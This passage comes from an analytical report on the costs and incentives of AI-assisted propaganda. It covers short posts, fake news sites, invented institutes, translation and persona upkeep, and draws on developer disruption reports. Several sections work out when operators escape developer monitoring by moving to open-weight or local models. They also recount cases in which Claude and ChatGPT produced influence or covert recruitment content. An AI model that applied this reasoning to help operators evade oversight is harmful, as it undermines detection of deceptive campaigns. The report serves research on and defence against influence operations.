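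The left side is the expected penalty per output. The right side is the cost of reviewing one output, multiplied by the closed model's advantage. If 75% of the closed model's outputs are usable and 70% of the open model's are, the closed model produces 7% more usable outputs, so the right side is 6 cents × 0.07, or about 0.4 cents. At a penalty of $3.75, the operator switches to the open model once the detection rate passes 0.11%. Without an open model, the developer would have had to detect 4.4% of outputs before the operator stopped using the closed one.

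A nearly equal open model also limits the total cost that monitoring can add for an operator. In Musser's example, where both models have usable shares above 50% and the open one is 90% as good, perfect monitoring adds less than $250,000 to a campaign of 10 million posts. Musser's sensitivity analysis gives $740,000 for models with usable shares of 75% and 70%, but the paper's inequality yields about $96,000 at the average values, so the lower estimate is safer.

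In 2023 Musser thought a detection rate of around 1% might push operators to open models. In the worked example, operators would switch at 1% only if the closed model produced about 60% more usable posts than the open one. The gap is probably much smaller now. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), a closed model first matched the score of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, 93 days before December 3, 2026, and that of Amazon Ergo, the best American one, 177 days before that date. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

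These indexes measure general ability, and a gap of three or four months on them may not show up in a 40-token post. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2024) found that many small open-weight models, which run on a personal computer, performed comparably to much larger ones. Running the larger Llama 3 70B on a rented machine would have cost $9 for a month's output of 300 articles, compared with 30 cents for Google's Gemini and an estimated $4,500 for human writers. Running the model privately therefore cost thirty times as much as using the monitored service, but only 0.2% of the human price. If the open model is as good as the closed one, the right side of the inequality is zero, and any monitoring is a reason to switch. Refusals are also a reason to switch, because a closed model that declines a third of an operator's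 requests can't have a usable share above 67%, however well it writes.

At least one large operation seems to have done this. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,646 French articles from the Russian campaign Storm-1516, part of which investigators also call CopyCop. Its tests supported an earlier attribution of the text to Meta's open-weight Llama 3 family, and suggested that the operators had also used models from the French company Mistral.

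Yet other operators keep using closed models and keep getting caught. Musser foresaw this, arguing that ease of use may influence propagandists more than raw ability. It is hard to tell how common such operators are, because OpenAI and Anthropic can report only on people who use their own models and can't count those who have moved to models that nobody monitors.

### Training a model of one's own

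An operator can also spend money up front to improve a model. A cheap way to do this is fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the desired text. In Musser's example, an operator spends $600 to fine-tune an open model so that 85% of its outputs are usable. A closed model performs equally well, but each output carries a 0.1% risk of detection. The fine-tuned model becomes cheaper after about 130,000 outputs, with a 95% range from 38,000 to 420,000. Smaller campaigns therefore spend less with the closed model, even if they expect bans. Open models have since improved, which weakens this result because an operator may no longer need to fine-tune one to write short posts.

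Training a model from scratch saves money only at an enormous scale. Musser puts the cost at $4.6 million, an estimate for GPT-3, and assumes that training raises the share of usable outputs from 85% to 100%. If a person still reviews every post, the investment pays off only after about 410 million outputs. The Chinese government reportedly fabricates about 448 million comments a year, but many separate officials write them, and none of them would gain from paying for the model. The operator would also risk someone releasing a good enough free model in the meantime, which did later happen.

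If the custom model needed no human help, however, it would recover its $4.6 million training cost after 10.7 million outputs, about one fortieth as many. Each post would save the writer's whole wage (44 cents, Musser's average) minus a cent for computing. A free open-weight model that can work unsupervised would save as much per post with no training cost.

### Fifty posts at a time in Kenya

Musser's formula counts all posts equally, whoever writes them, so it probably understates what a model offers. Human propagandists save time by pasting the same text repeatedly, which helps investigators link their accounts. A model can word each post differently for a hundredth of a cent. Some of the Egyptian and Saudi accounts in Twitter's data posted automated quotations from the Quran, which cost almost nothing to produce. A model wouldn't save those operators money, but it would give them much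 better posts.

Other omissions make the savings look too large. An agency whose funding depends on the size of its staff has little reason to replace them with a model. More importantly, the formula leaves out all costs after a post is ready to publish.

A Kenyan operation that Anthropic shut down in 2026 produced posts about as cheaply as anyone can. One person had Claude write political tweets in batches of 50 and told it to make them look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. Many praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition was falling apart ahead of the 2027 election. The operator chose the topics, arguments and hashtags and often supplied draft tweets, so Claude contributed mainly volume and a natural tone. The operator also used this method to advertise shops, with a link in every fifth post.

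OpenAI had tipped Anthropic off after finding that the operator had returned to OpenAI's platform following earlier misuse. The operator had therefore used at least two monitored services, which fits Musser's view that bans are a nuisance people work around. But because OpenAI shared the tip, the operator also lost access to Anthropic's model.

Anthropic rated the campaign Category One on the Breakout Scale. The tweets circulated only among fake accounts and local influencers on a single platform, and Anthropic found they did not reach or influence any real people.

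Willison gives the current price of Claude Opus 5.5 as twice that of Kimi K3.1 Pro. At that price, 50 short posts cost about 4 cents to generate. A writer paid 30 cents a post would charge $15, and a reviewer for the model's posts would charge $3, so using the model saves about $12 a batch. The Social Design Agency paid 65 cents for each click on its advertisements, and at that rate $12 buys 18 visits to a fake article. Chen and colleagues estimate a cost of $7 to $100 per persuaded voter, so $12 would be enough to persuade two people at most.

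## Long articles, fake news sites and invented research institutes

A model has few chances to make a mistake in a 40-token comment, but a 750-word article, or about 1,000 tokens, has to keep to one argument and one set of facts throughout. An operator whose model can write such articles can build a whole outlet, so that people who click on a link in a post arrive at what looks like a newspaper or a research institute.

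Most of what a fake news site publishes is there to make it look real. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied DC Weekly, a site with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. It helped spread over a dozen invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated one about yachts that President Zelenskyy had supposedly bought. But most of the 22,889 articles the site posted between April and November 2023 were ordinary news, which gave the invented stories a believable setting. Operators need a lot of this filler, but they can copy it instead of writing it.

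### Three ways to fill a site

Prigozhin's people offered a Central African journalist about $50 per article. At that rate, 1,000 articles would cost about $50,000. Claude Opus 5.5, at its current price of $20 per million tokens, would generate them for about $20. Copying 1,000 articles from other websites costs almost nothing.

Checking the model's work costs far more than generating it. If a writer takes a day to write an article and a reviewer takes 15 minutes to check one, the review speed-up (α) is 32 and each reviewed article costs about $1.58. The model then breaks even with hired writers when only 3% of its articles are usable, compared with about 25% for short posts, because reading a long text is much faster than writing one. Even if the writer produced four articles a day, the threshold would be only 13%.

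| Method | Cost of 1,000 articles | What the operator gets | Main risk of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring writers | $50,000 | New reporting on any subject | Writers talk or leak files |
| Model with a reviewer | $1,600 | New wording on any subject | The developer sees the requests |
| Model alone | $20 | The same, with more mistakes | The developer sees the requests, and stray instructions appear in print |
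| Copying | Almost nothing | Professional work, but only what someone has already published | A web search finds the original, and its author objects |

Using a model to write articles eliminates nearly all the cost of hiring writers, but it is no cheaper than copying existing articles. An operator who could copy articles has a reason to generate them only if the new text serves a purpose that copied text can't.

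### How well generated articles persuade

Models could write usable propaganda articles before ChatGPT existed. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports a December 2021 test of GPT-3 against six real articles from covert Iranian or Russian campaigns. For each topic, the researchers gave the model a sentence or two with the original's main point, plus three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples of style, and had it write three versions. Each of the 8,221 American adults surveyed first rated the main claims of four topics without reading anything about them, then read an article on each of the other two and rated those claims. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border.

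| What people had read on the topic | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| Real propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3, all articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3, without the two articles that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3, with a prompt edited for fluent English | 46.4% |
| GPT-3, edited prompt and best of three versions | 52.7% |

The last figure overstates the model's performance, because the researchers used the survey results to identify the best versions, and an operator would not have those results when choosing what to publish. The real propaganda was also easy to match, since only 38.7% of readers found it trustworthy. The originals were short for articles, at 151 to 308 words.

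Small differences in persuasiveness can matter more than the price of text. GPT-3's unedited articles raised agreement by 19.1 points, compared with 23 for the real propaganda. If the port agency from the earlier example replaced its writers with free text that was similarly 83% as persuasive, its cost per persuaded person would fall only from $62.50 to about $60. With text from the edited prompts, which had 96% of the propaganda's effect, the cost would fall to about $52.

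Still, 89% of GPT-3's output in this experiment was usable by a loose standard, far above the 3% or 13% needed to beat a paid writer. In other early experiments by Kreps and colleagues, cited in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, readers found AI-written news at least as credible as news written by people. AI's ability to write long articles had therefore probably crossed the break-even threshold against hired writers by 2021.

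### What changed when a copying site adopted AI

At $50 each, DC Weekly's 22,889 articles would have cost more than $1.1 million to commission, but the site had no writers for AI to replace. Until September 20, 2023, its operators copied stories word for word, mostly from the partisan American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT, and sometimes replaced the original publisher's name with their own. They signed the stories with the names of invented journalists. They then began using GPT-3 to rewrite stories taken largely from Fox News and Russian state media. The date of the change is clear because an article from the first day included a notice that the model had generated it.

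Wack and colleagues found that after the site switched away from copying, its daily output rose to 2.4 times the earlier level. Their baseline was the busier part of the copying period, because the site had slowed down in the two months before the switch. They did not compare the site with a similar one that kept copying, so some of the rise may have had other causes.

AI probably raised output by giving the operators more suitable stories. Copying was already quick, but only a few partisan sites published articles with the slant the operators wanted. A model could add that slant to a story from almost anywhere. Notes that the model accidentally left in some articles refer to instructions to be cynical about NATO and to favour Donald Trump over Joe Biden. Other notes contain importance scores for the source articles, so AI probably helped choose what to publish as well.

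The researchers also report a wider range of topics. They used a statistical model with 28 topics to calculate the entropy of each article's mix, which is zero for a single-topic article and rises as an article combines more topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This shows that individual articles mixed more topics, but a site with a thousand single-topic articles would score zero even if each covered a different subject. The longer list of sources is better evidence of breadth. The mix also shifted towards guns and crime, even after the researchers controlled for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel, though they could not tell whether the operators intended this.

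To see whether quality had suffered, the researchers tested ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period on 880 American adults. Both sets substantially raised agreement with the articles' main claims. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the website equally credible in both periods. Professional partisan writers had written the copied articles, so matching them was an achievement for GPT-3. For the operators, though, the gain was more articles of about the same persuasive power, at an unknown cost.

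### Seventy news sites and one account

LKM Company, the French advertising agency whose network Anthropic rated Category Two, registered the web addresses for about 70 invented news sites within ten weeks in mid-2025. Each site had a matching X account and fake journalists, and more than 250 other fake accounts posted comments to promote the articles. The sites took different political sides, apparently depending on who was paying.

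The agency's software produced all the articles through the same process. It sent Claude a request, often with a real news story to rewrite, and required the answer in a fixed, machine-readable format. Each article had to have an exact number of characters, three or four links to other pages on the same site, and web formatting, so that the software could publish it without anyone laying out a page. The process produced at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, or roughly 127 per site.

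At $50 each, these articles would have cost about $446,000. At the current price of Claude Opus 5.5, generating 8,913 articles of 750 words would cost about $180. But the agency did not save the difference, because it would hardly have ordered so many articles from writers. Most of the articles Anthropic examined had drawn little visible engagement, and it found no sign that they had spread beyond the network's own sites and accounts. Anthropic says it stopped the operation before it could build an audience, but thousands of articles had not attracted one by themselves.

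The agency focused particularly on the Democratic Republic of Congo, publishing 318 articles that mostly supported its government, including in its conflict with Rwanda. Anthropic suspects that one or more customers had a stake in that conflict but could not confirm who they were. If those articles were the paid message and the rest were filler, the agency published 27 filler articles for each paid one. Cheap AI generation makes that ratio affordable, but so would copying existing articles.

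Investigators soon found the network despite the rewriting. On September 11, 2025, its sites published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, with a different tone for each region. The sites also shared hosting, which let investigators connect them to a single operator account.

### Institutes that copied or hired

Two Russian operations that had access to ChatGPT used older methods to fill their invented research institutes with content. The International Burke Institute presents itself as an expert community based in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a check of 36 articles linked to experts on the institute's website, 34 of which had first been published elsewhere. None of the site's articles came from OpenAI's models. The operators mainly used ChatGPT for social media posts advertising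 the site.

Copying made sense here because the institute had to look authoritative, and real scholarship does that better than a model's imitation. The operators couldn't copy the material that carried their own message, which included a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia and hostile reports on countries such as France and Germany. Some of the site's text appears to be machine-translated from a Slavic language. For example, one article calls Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light.

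The borrowed material was easy to check. The site credited a migration study to an Australian professor of food science whose name resembled that of one of its real authors. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, found that some of the listed experts had died before the institute existed, and reached another who denied any connection with it. Brandt, in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, reports that the list also included at least three current and former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, none of whom had heard of the institute. OpenAI found the website by following the AI-written posts, not through the copied material. The institute says it is a legitimate think tank.

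OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of Category Three. Most posts had few views, though its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

The other operation, which OpenAI named Dark Clark, ran a Social Research Center that claimed to study relations between India and Latin America. According to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026), the operators used the invented identity "Mia Clark" to hire researchers in Latin America, pay their salaries and direct their work. The centre published more than 60 articles. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of this was original research by employees who apparently had no idea they were working for Russians.

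The researchers' salaries are unknown. At $500 an article, ten times the Central African rate, 60 articles would cost $30,000, while a model could generate them for little more than a dollar. The operators did use a model, but mostly to write reports to their superiors. Their researchers could interview experts and deal with people under their own names, which gave the centre a real presence in the region. Employees who believe the work is genuine also have no secret to leak.

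Dark Clark was the first operation that OpenAI rated Category Five (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026). But the rating is based on a hoax separate from the research centre, so it offers little evidence of the centre's value. The operators said they had posed as education officials in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles during the Second World War. Peruvian and Polish media covered the story, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded. The hoax needed a believable email and a well-chosen historical grievance, but no long articles from the operators.

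### Where generation beats copying

For plain filler, no level of long-form writing ability makes generation cheaper than copying existing articles, because copying is free. Generation has an advantage when an operator needs a text that does not exist yet. The French network, for example, rewrote individual news stories with opposite political slants for different audiences, and added politics to stories that had none. An operator who copies would have to find a suitable article for each side, while another version from a model costs about two cents.

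Avoiding duplicate text is a weaker advantage. After DC Weekly switched to AI, searching for a sentence from one of its articles no longer turned up the original. Wack and colleagues could still match many articles to their sources because the facts, quotations and images were the same and the stories appeared on the same day. Malaysia Pulse, a fake news site belonging to the Turkish-linked platform that Anthropic exposed, used Claude to rewrite local reporting several times before publishing it under invented names. More rewriting disguises the wording further but can't hide shared hosting or a suspicious publication time.

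New wording should also help articles appear in search results, because search engines often filter out duplicate pages. The French agency designed its articles to raise its sites' search rankings, and operators may hope that chatbots will repeat the articles. But no public evidence shows that the rankings rose, and the lack of engagement suggests that any gain was small.

Operators got their best results from articles they placed in other people's publications. Editors are unlikely to accept a text that has already appeared under someone else's name. An Iranian operation used ChatGPT to polish long English articles and draft pitches to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles, and one outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers, according to Antoniuk. OpenAI rated this work Category Four, but the same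 operators' social media comments only Category Two. In NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), Darren Linvill said that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to produce publishable English a few years ago.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) reports that a Chinese operation placed AI-written articles attacking the United States in mainstream Latin American outlets. Some ran as sponsored content, according to Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025), so good text did not always remove the need to pay for space.

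When a model's articles get published without payment, the operation saves far more on space than on writing. The Company, the Russian network in Africa, paid an average of $659 to place an article. At that rate, space for 100 articles would cost about $66,000, compared with $5,000 for writing them. If the Iranians got their space for free, the model helped them more by getting articles past editors than by replacing writers. However, one of the invented journalists posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can publish without review.

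## Working in languages the operator does not speak

The Iranian operators who placed articles with English-language editors needed good English, which a model could supply. Many other operators want to reach people whose language they write badly or not at all. Their savings from using a model depend on how good the language has to be. A model that produces understandable translations replaces a translator. One that writes native-sounding text, with nothing to mark the writer as an outsider, replaces a local writer. One that can hold a live conversation for days, following the replies and sounding native in the other person's dialect, replaces a local agent.

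### Understandable translation

The American translation company Hanna (2025) charges $130 per thousand words for Spanish, $160 for twelve other common languages, including Arabic and Swahili, and $190 for the rest. In *Last Translation Benchmark*, Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) put the cost of having a model translate a thousand texts, averaging 19 words each, at 20 cents, or about one cent per thousand words.

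Long before chatbots, though, an operator who only needed to be understood could use Google Translate or similar free services instead of hiring translators, so this kind of translation already cost almost nothing in widely written languages. The first chatbots were no improvement. *Nsanku* (2026), a study of Ghanaian languages, recounts that in 2023 ChatGPT did worse than traditional translation software in 84.1% of the languages tested, and that African languages fared especially badly.

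Models have since caught up, but unevenly. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 93.0 on widely written languages, 91.6 on less common ones and 79.4 on those with the least written material. The next-best model on that last group scored only 64.4. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), which tested somewhat older models, found that translation into African languages was the hardest of seven tasks, with low scores for Wolof and Yoruba.

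An operator may not need a leading model to work in languages they do not speak. *TranslatePsy-AfriSLM* (2026) describes a specialised translation model with 0.8 billion parameters that beat a general model with 122 billion parameters on three tests of African-language translation. The smaller model can run on an ordinary laptop, so no developer would see what an operator translated with it.

### Text that passes as native

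The Social Design Agency was still paying translators in 2024, when anyone could translate for free, so it presumably wanted something better than understandable text. *Alexandria* (El Mekki, Magdy and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between understandable and local-sounding translations in Arabic, whose speakers share a standard language for formal writing but mostly talk in regional dialects. Native speakers in 13 countries rated models' translations of everyday conversations on a five-point scale, once for meaning and once for whether they sounded local. In the second rating, a 5 meant fully native, a 4 clearly local but a little stiff, and a 3 an awkward mixture of dialect and formal Arabic.

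| Country | Gemini 3 Flash: meaning | Gemini 3 Flash: sounds local | Aya Expanse 32B: meaning | Aya Expanse 32B: sounds local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 4.98 | 4.63 | 4.89 | 3.26 |
| Yemen | 4.74 | 4.49 | 4.60 | 2.25 |
| Morocco | 4.73 | 4.35 | 4.09 | 2.76 |
| Syria | 4.07 | 3.92 | 3.91 | 3.51 |
| Mauritania | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.64 | 2.04 |

Aya Expanse, an open-weight model from 2024, conveyed the meaning nearly as well as Gemini in most of these countries but sounded much more foreign. Command A, a larger open-weight model from 2025, closed most of that gap in every country in the table except Mauritania. Gemini scored about 4 or higher for sounding local in ten of the 13 countries. Each country had only one to three raters, so differences between countries are less reliable than differences between models. Jordan's single rater, for example, gave almost every model full marks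 for meaning.

Short posts may pass even more easily. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) asked native-speaking AI researchers to tell human from machine text in nine languages. The researchers usually saw one of each side by side, and were right 87.6% of the time on average. On single tweets in Arabic dialects, accuracy fell to 50.1%, no better than guessing. In the Levantine dialect, spoken in Syria and neighbouring countries, the annotator identified only 14.7% of GPT-4o's tweets as machine-written and wrongly suspected 30.7% of the human ones. This was one student judging the output of a 2024 model, so the exact figures mean little. Accuracy on Arabic news articles was much higher, at 93% to 100%. The study also did not test whether readers could tell that a writer was foreign.

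Language models handle idiom and custom less well than everyday talk. *Beyond Fluency* (Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on 31 expert-written prompts about Saudi idioms, vocabulary and culture, and they scored between 42.7% and 53.1%. Further training helps smaller models with the dialect itself. In *Saudi-Dialect-ALLaM* (2025), native speakers rated two small general-purpose models at about 28% for correct dialect and a model fine-tuned on Saudi text at 69%.

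An operator who can't judge the AI's text can hire a native speaker to check it, but this may cancel the saving from using AI. Language Link's *Translation Services* (2025), a price sheet for Washington State, lists urgent translation at 29 cents a word and proofreading at the same price. Hiring someone to write from scratch can cost less where wages are low. The Central African rate of $50 an article is about 7 cents a word if the article is 750 words long.

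### How language gives operators away

Readers miss some translation errors unless they are told what to look for. Zouhar and colleagues collected texts that leading models translate badly, such as a sentence about two nurses who share the men's 100-metre record. Every leading model shown for that example turned the nurses into women in Czech. When people fluent in both languages rated a sample of translations, they gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 77 out of 100 and human translators 81. After the researchers told them which error to look for, they gave Gemini 68 and the human translators 91. Google Translate's score fell from 39 to 28, so even on texts chosen because leading models translate them badly, the best models are far ahead of the free service that operators used to rely on.

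Some investigators, who know what to look for, still find operators through their language. The Russians behind the International Burke Institute told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian. Yet a website article that ChatGPT had not written mentioned the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for "traffic light". OpenAI also noticed a supposedly American Telegram channel whose profile promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a similar slip by Stop News, a Russian operation aimed partly at French-speaking Africa. A video caption used the French word "ces" where it needed "ses", which sounds the same. ChatGPT's translation of the script had no such error, so someone had probably transcribed the caption from the audio without having a French speaker check it.

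In Taiwan, errors in converting the mainland's simplified characters to traditional ones used to be a key sign of a foreign operation. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), an interview study of Taiwan and India with the same title as the DC Weekly paper, reports that AI helps operators avoid these errors. But unusually good English can also raise suspicion. Ethan Tu, the founder of Taiwan AI Labs, noticed accounts that argued on a Taiwanese forum and also argued in excellent English about the United States. He doubted that real Taiwanese users could switch so quickly and so well.

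Nobody has published how often investigators identify foreign operators by language alone, and the rate can't be estimated from the known cases because they include only operators who were caught.

### Spanish and Russian at the state-media desk

Anthropic banned four accounts whose users were preparing material for Russian state media. One user, a contractor, had Claude turn Telegram posts into Latin American Spanish articles for Sputnik en Español and a supposedly independent Telegram channel. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn Romanian and Moldovan news, opinion polls and opposition posts into Russian articles for Sputnik Moldova and the news agency RIA Novosti. An employee of a state outlet used Claude to produce English headlines, captions and voiceover scripts for live television.

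According to Anthropic, each person produced as much as a team of trained editorial staff normally would. Translating a 500-word article into Spanish would cost $65 at Hanna's rate and about half a cent with a model. But these were professional newsrooms, and a Sputnik presenter supervised the Spanish contractor's work. Some of the staff probably knew both languages already, in which case Claude saved them time but gave them no new ability.

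The case is stronger evidence that the text was good enough to publish than that the translation had an effect. Anthropic matched some of Claude's output to published posts and to copy that went on air. One matched Telegram post had about 2,000 views, but the outlets already had audiences, so their reach doesn't show what the translation achieved.

### Days of conversation in Syrian Arabic

Another of Anthropic's cases involved a much harder task, recruiting informants who could report on Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. The user was based in China and spoke no Arabic. Over several days, Claude drafted messages in Syrian dialect to people who might have access to those units, and translated their replies as they arrived. The user also had it play an Arabic-speaking expert who checked the messages for dialect, military vocabulary and likely effect on the recipient. Claude refused some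 other requests, including one for covert interrogation.

Anthropic classifies the case as surveillance and suspects with low confidence that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security. Someone trying to change a stranger's political views in private would need the same command of the language. The case shows that by mid-2026 a model could keep such a conversation going in at least one dialect. Anthropic calls the outreach credible but reports no successful recruitment.

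A human interpreter might cost roughly $37 an hour, based on a State of Florida price sheet that lists telephone interpreting in languages other than Spanish at 61 cents a minute. At the current price of Claude Opus 5.5, writing a thousand messages of 100 tokens would cost $2, plus the cost of having the model reread the conversation. For this user, the fee was probably a smaller problem than secrecy. An ordinary interpreter would have learned about the secret recruitment effort and might have refused to help or told someone. Finding a trustworthy speaker of Syrian Arabic in China could take much longer than the conversation.

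In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and ElShiekh (2026) had five leading models grade answers about Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic. All five struggled most when grading required a native speaker's unspoken cultural judgement. A model that checks its own writing in an Arabic dialect may approve mistakes that a native speaker would notice, and a user who doesn't know Arabic would be unable to spot them.

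### The price of a tenth language

Suppose an operator that publishes in nine languages wants to add a tenth. Each month it puts out 500 posts of 30 words and 20 articles of 750 words, or 30,000 words in total. Hanna's price list covers translation by a person and, at a discount for clients who allow it, translation with AI that a person presumably still checks. The last column uses Zouhar and colleagues' figure for a model.

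| Tenth language | Translators | Translators using AI | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | $3,900 | $2,100 | 30 cents |
| Arabic or Swahili | $4,800 | $3,000 | 30 cents |
| A less common language | $5,700 | $3,900 | 30 cents |

Replacing translators with a language model saves the most money in languages whose speakers are scarce, because translators charge more for those languages while the model costs the same in every language. Certified Languages' *Document Translations Pricing Model* lists 28 cents a word for French and 38 cents for Karen, a language of Myanmar and Thailand. An operator who needs 30,000 words translated a month would save $8,400 in French and $11,400 in Karen.

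The advantage disappears when a person is involved in the process. Hanna's discount is worth about 6 cents a word in every row, or $1,800 a month, which is 46% of the Spanish bill but only 32% of the bill for a less common language. Models also make the most mistakes in less common languages, so the biggest savings go to operators who are willing to publish unchecked text.

An operator in Moscow would also save less than American prices suggest. The Social Design Agency's translators earned about $890 a month. One who managed 1,500 words a day could translate all 30,000 words in 20 working days, at 3 cents a word. But low wages would not help the firm much with Karen if nobody in Moscow could translate it.

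### More people or only more markets

Translation is a small part of the cost of entering a new market. Suppose the port agency repeats its three-month campaign in an Arabic-speaking country, again spending $80,000 on research, accounts, exposure and replacements and persuading 1,600 people. Human translators would add $14,400, bringing the cost per persuaded person to $59. With a model translating instead, it would be $50, or 15% less.

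The port agency still has to do the research, even if the model is fluent. El Mekki and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the English conversations for their test, each set in a particular country. One Saudi scenario had people performing the Umrah pilgrimage in Medina instead of Mecca. Local participants rejected an average of 2.9% of the sentences as irrelevant. If each rejected sentence had been a bad post, the error rate would have been about ten times the level at which the agency could stop checking.

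Writing good French does not give an operator a trusted outlet. Stop News appeared to have partnerships with British websites, but the French government agency VIGINUM and other researchers found that it had probably exploited technical flaws to add its content without the owners' knowledge. Stop News's Africa-focused account on X had 172 followers in August 2025. Its YouTube videos did better, averaging about 5,100 views, though OpenAI saw no sign that people had shared them. A Chinese operation in the same OpenAI report generated large batches of Cantonese comments about Hong Kong activists, and most of its posts got little or no response. The French agency with 70 news sites did no better in about 20 languages, the same number that one Iranian group planned to use.

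Adding a language can increase the number of people an operation persuades if the new audience is cheaper to reach or easier to persuade. If the port agency's $45,000 for exposure buys 200,000 viewers in either country, splitting the money between them still buys 200,000 viewers, and the agency has to pay for research twice. If viewers in the second country cost half as much, spending the whole sum there would reach 400,000. A model makes it cheap to search many countries for such audiences, but an operator that spends only the 30 cents a month on translation will not reach them.

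Ritwick Shrivastav, an Indian political consultant interviewed for *Generative Propaganda*, could work in any part of India because his local staff used ChatGPT to translate their own languages into broken but readable English. He still hired people who knew the area, but they did not need to share a language with him.

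## Keeping up a persona and holding conversations

Shrivastav's local staff knew the area, and because they were real people, they would also tell the same story about themselves a month later. An operator who talks to strangers under an invented identity has to maintain that consistency deliberately. A persona is consistent if its biography, style and views stay the same for as long as people deal with it, which can mean weeks of posts or private messages. For example, a persona presented as a dock worker with two children shouldn't say later that week that he has none.

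### Measuring consistency

*PICon* (2026), a method for questioning models that play a particular person, divides consistency into three parts. Internal consistency means the persona never contradicts itself. External consistency means it never contradicts facts about the world, for instance by claiming a degree from a university that did not yet exist. Retest consistency means it answers the same question the same way later. The researchers compared eight persona agents with 63 real people, and none of the agents did well on all three measures.

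To track a persona through a conversation, *SPASM* (2026) asks the model a fixed set of questions about its stable traits at the start. Before each later turn, it repeats the questions in a separate call that includes the conversation so far, and compares the meaning of the new answers with the first ones. The people or models in the conversation never see these questions. But a model might keep describing its character correctly while behaving quite differently, and *Stable Personas* (2026) warns that an assessment from a single source can't detect that.

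### How far models drift

Persona drift is researchers' term for a model's gradual loss of its assigned character. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which LLaMA-2-70B, an open-weight model, drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. One suspected cause, according to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), is that the instructions influence the model less as the conversation grows. If a persona description is 300 tokens long and each round adds 200, the description makes up 16% of the text the model works from after eight rounds and under 4% after 40.

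That model is now very old, but *Prompting Against Persona Drift* also cites work from 2026 in which several kinds of model followed their instructions less well as conversations got longer. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that drift also depends on the subject. In 100 simulated conversations of up to 15 turns on each of several subjects, models stayed close to their usual helpful-assistant character when discussing coding or writing, but moved well away from it when discussing emotional problems or the nature of AI. The study measured drift from the default character, not from an invented one, but a private conversation meant to change someone's politics probably has more in common with the emotional conversations than with the coding ones.

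Olejnik's tests of small local models gave the most encouraging results for operators. Four models each played eight personas, such as a sarcastic far-right one and an empathetic moderate, in replies to 180 threads from a Reddit debating forum. A local model scored every reply from 1 to 5 on style, tone and political stance, and the average of the three was the reply's persona fidelity. Typical scores were between 4.1 and 4.3, and none of the 11,520 replies was a refusal. Scores differed little between models and more between personas. When the scoring model could also see the thread, the empathetic moderate's scores rose and those of personas built on sarcasm or condescension mostly fell.

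If the choice of model hardly matters, the ability to write short replies in character had already reached saturation by 2025. But the replies were only about 300 characters long, and no persona had to remember what it had said the week before. One of the four models tested also served as the judge. Olejnik adds that this consistency could expose a persona, because an account that keeps exactly the same stance and rhetoric in every setting looks automated.

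Keeping a persona consistent over weeks depends partly on record-keeping, which operators can do outside the model. Anthropic found an account that ran Claude as a persona called "Deadshot", and linked the account to officials of the United Arab Emirates. A set-up file gave Deadshot the same mission in each of hundreds of sessions. Deadshot worked for the operator behind the scenes and did not have to fool anyone, but a similar file could hold a fake dock worker's biography. Such a file would not stop the model from drifting out of character in the middle of a long conversation.

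### What a contact has to be worth

A comment can reach thousands of readers, but a private conversation reaches one. It makes sense for an operator only if

**value of the contact > exposure cost + conversation cost**

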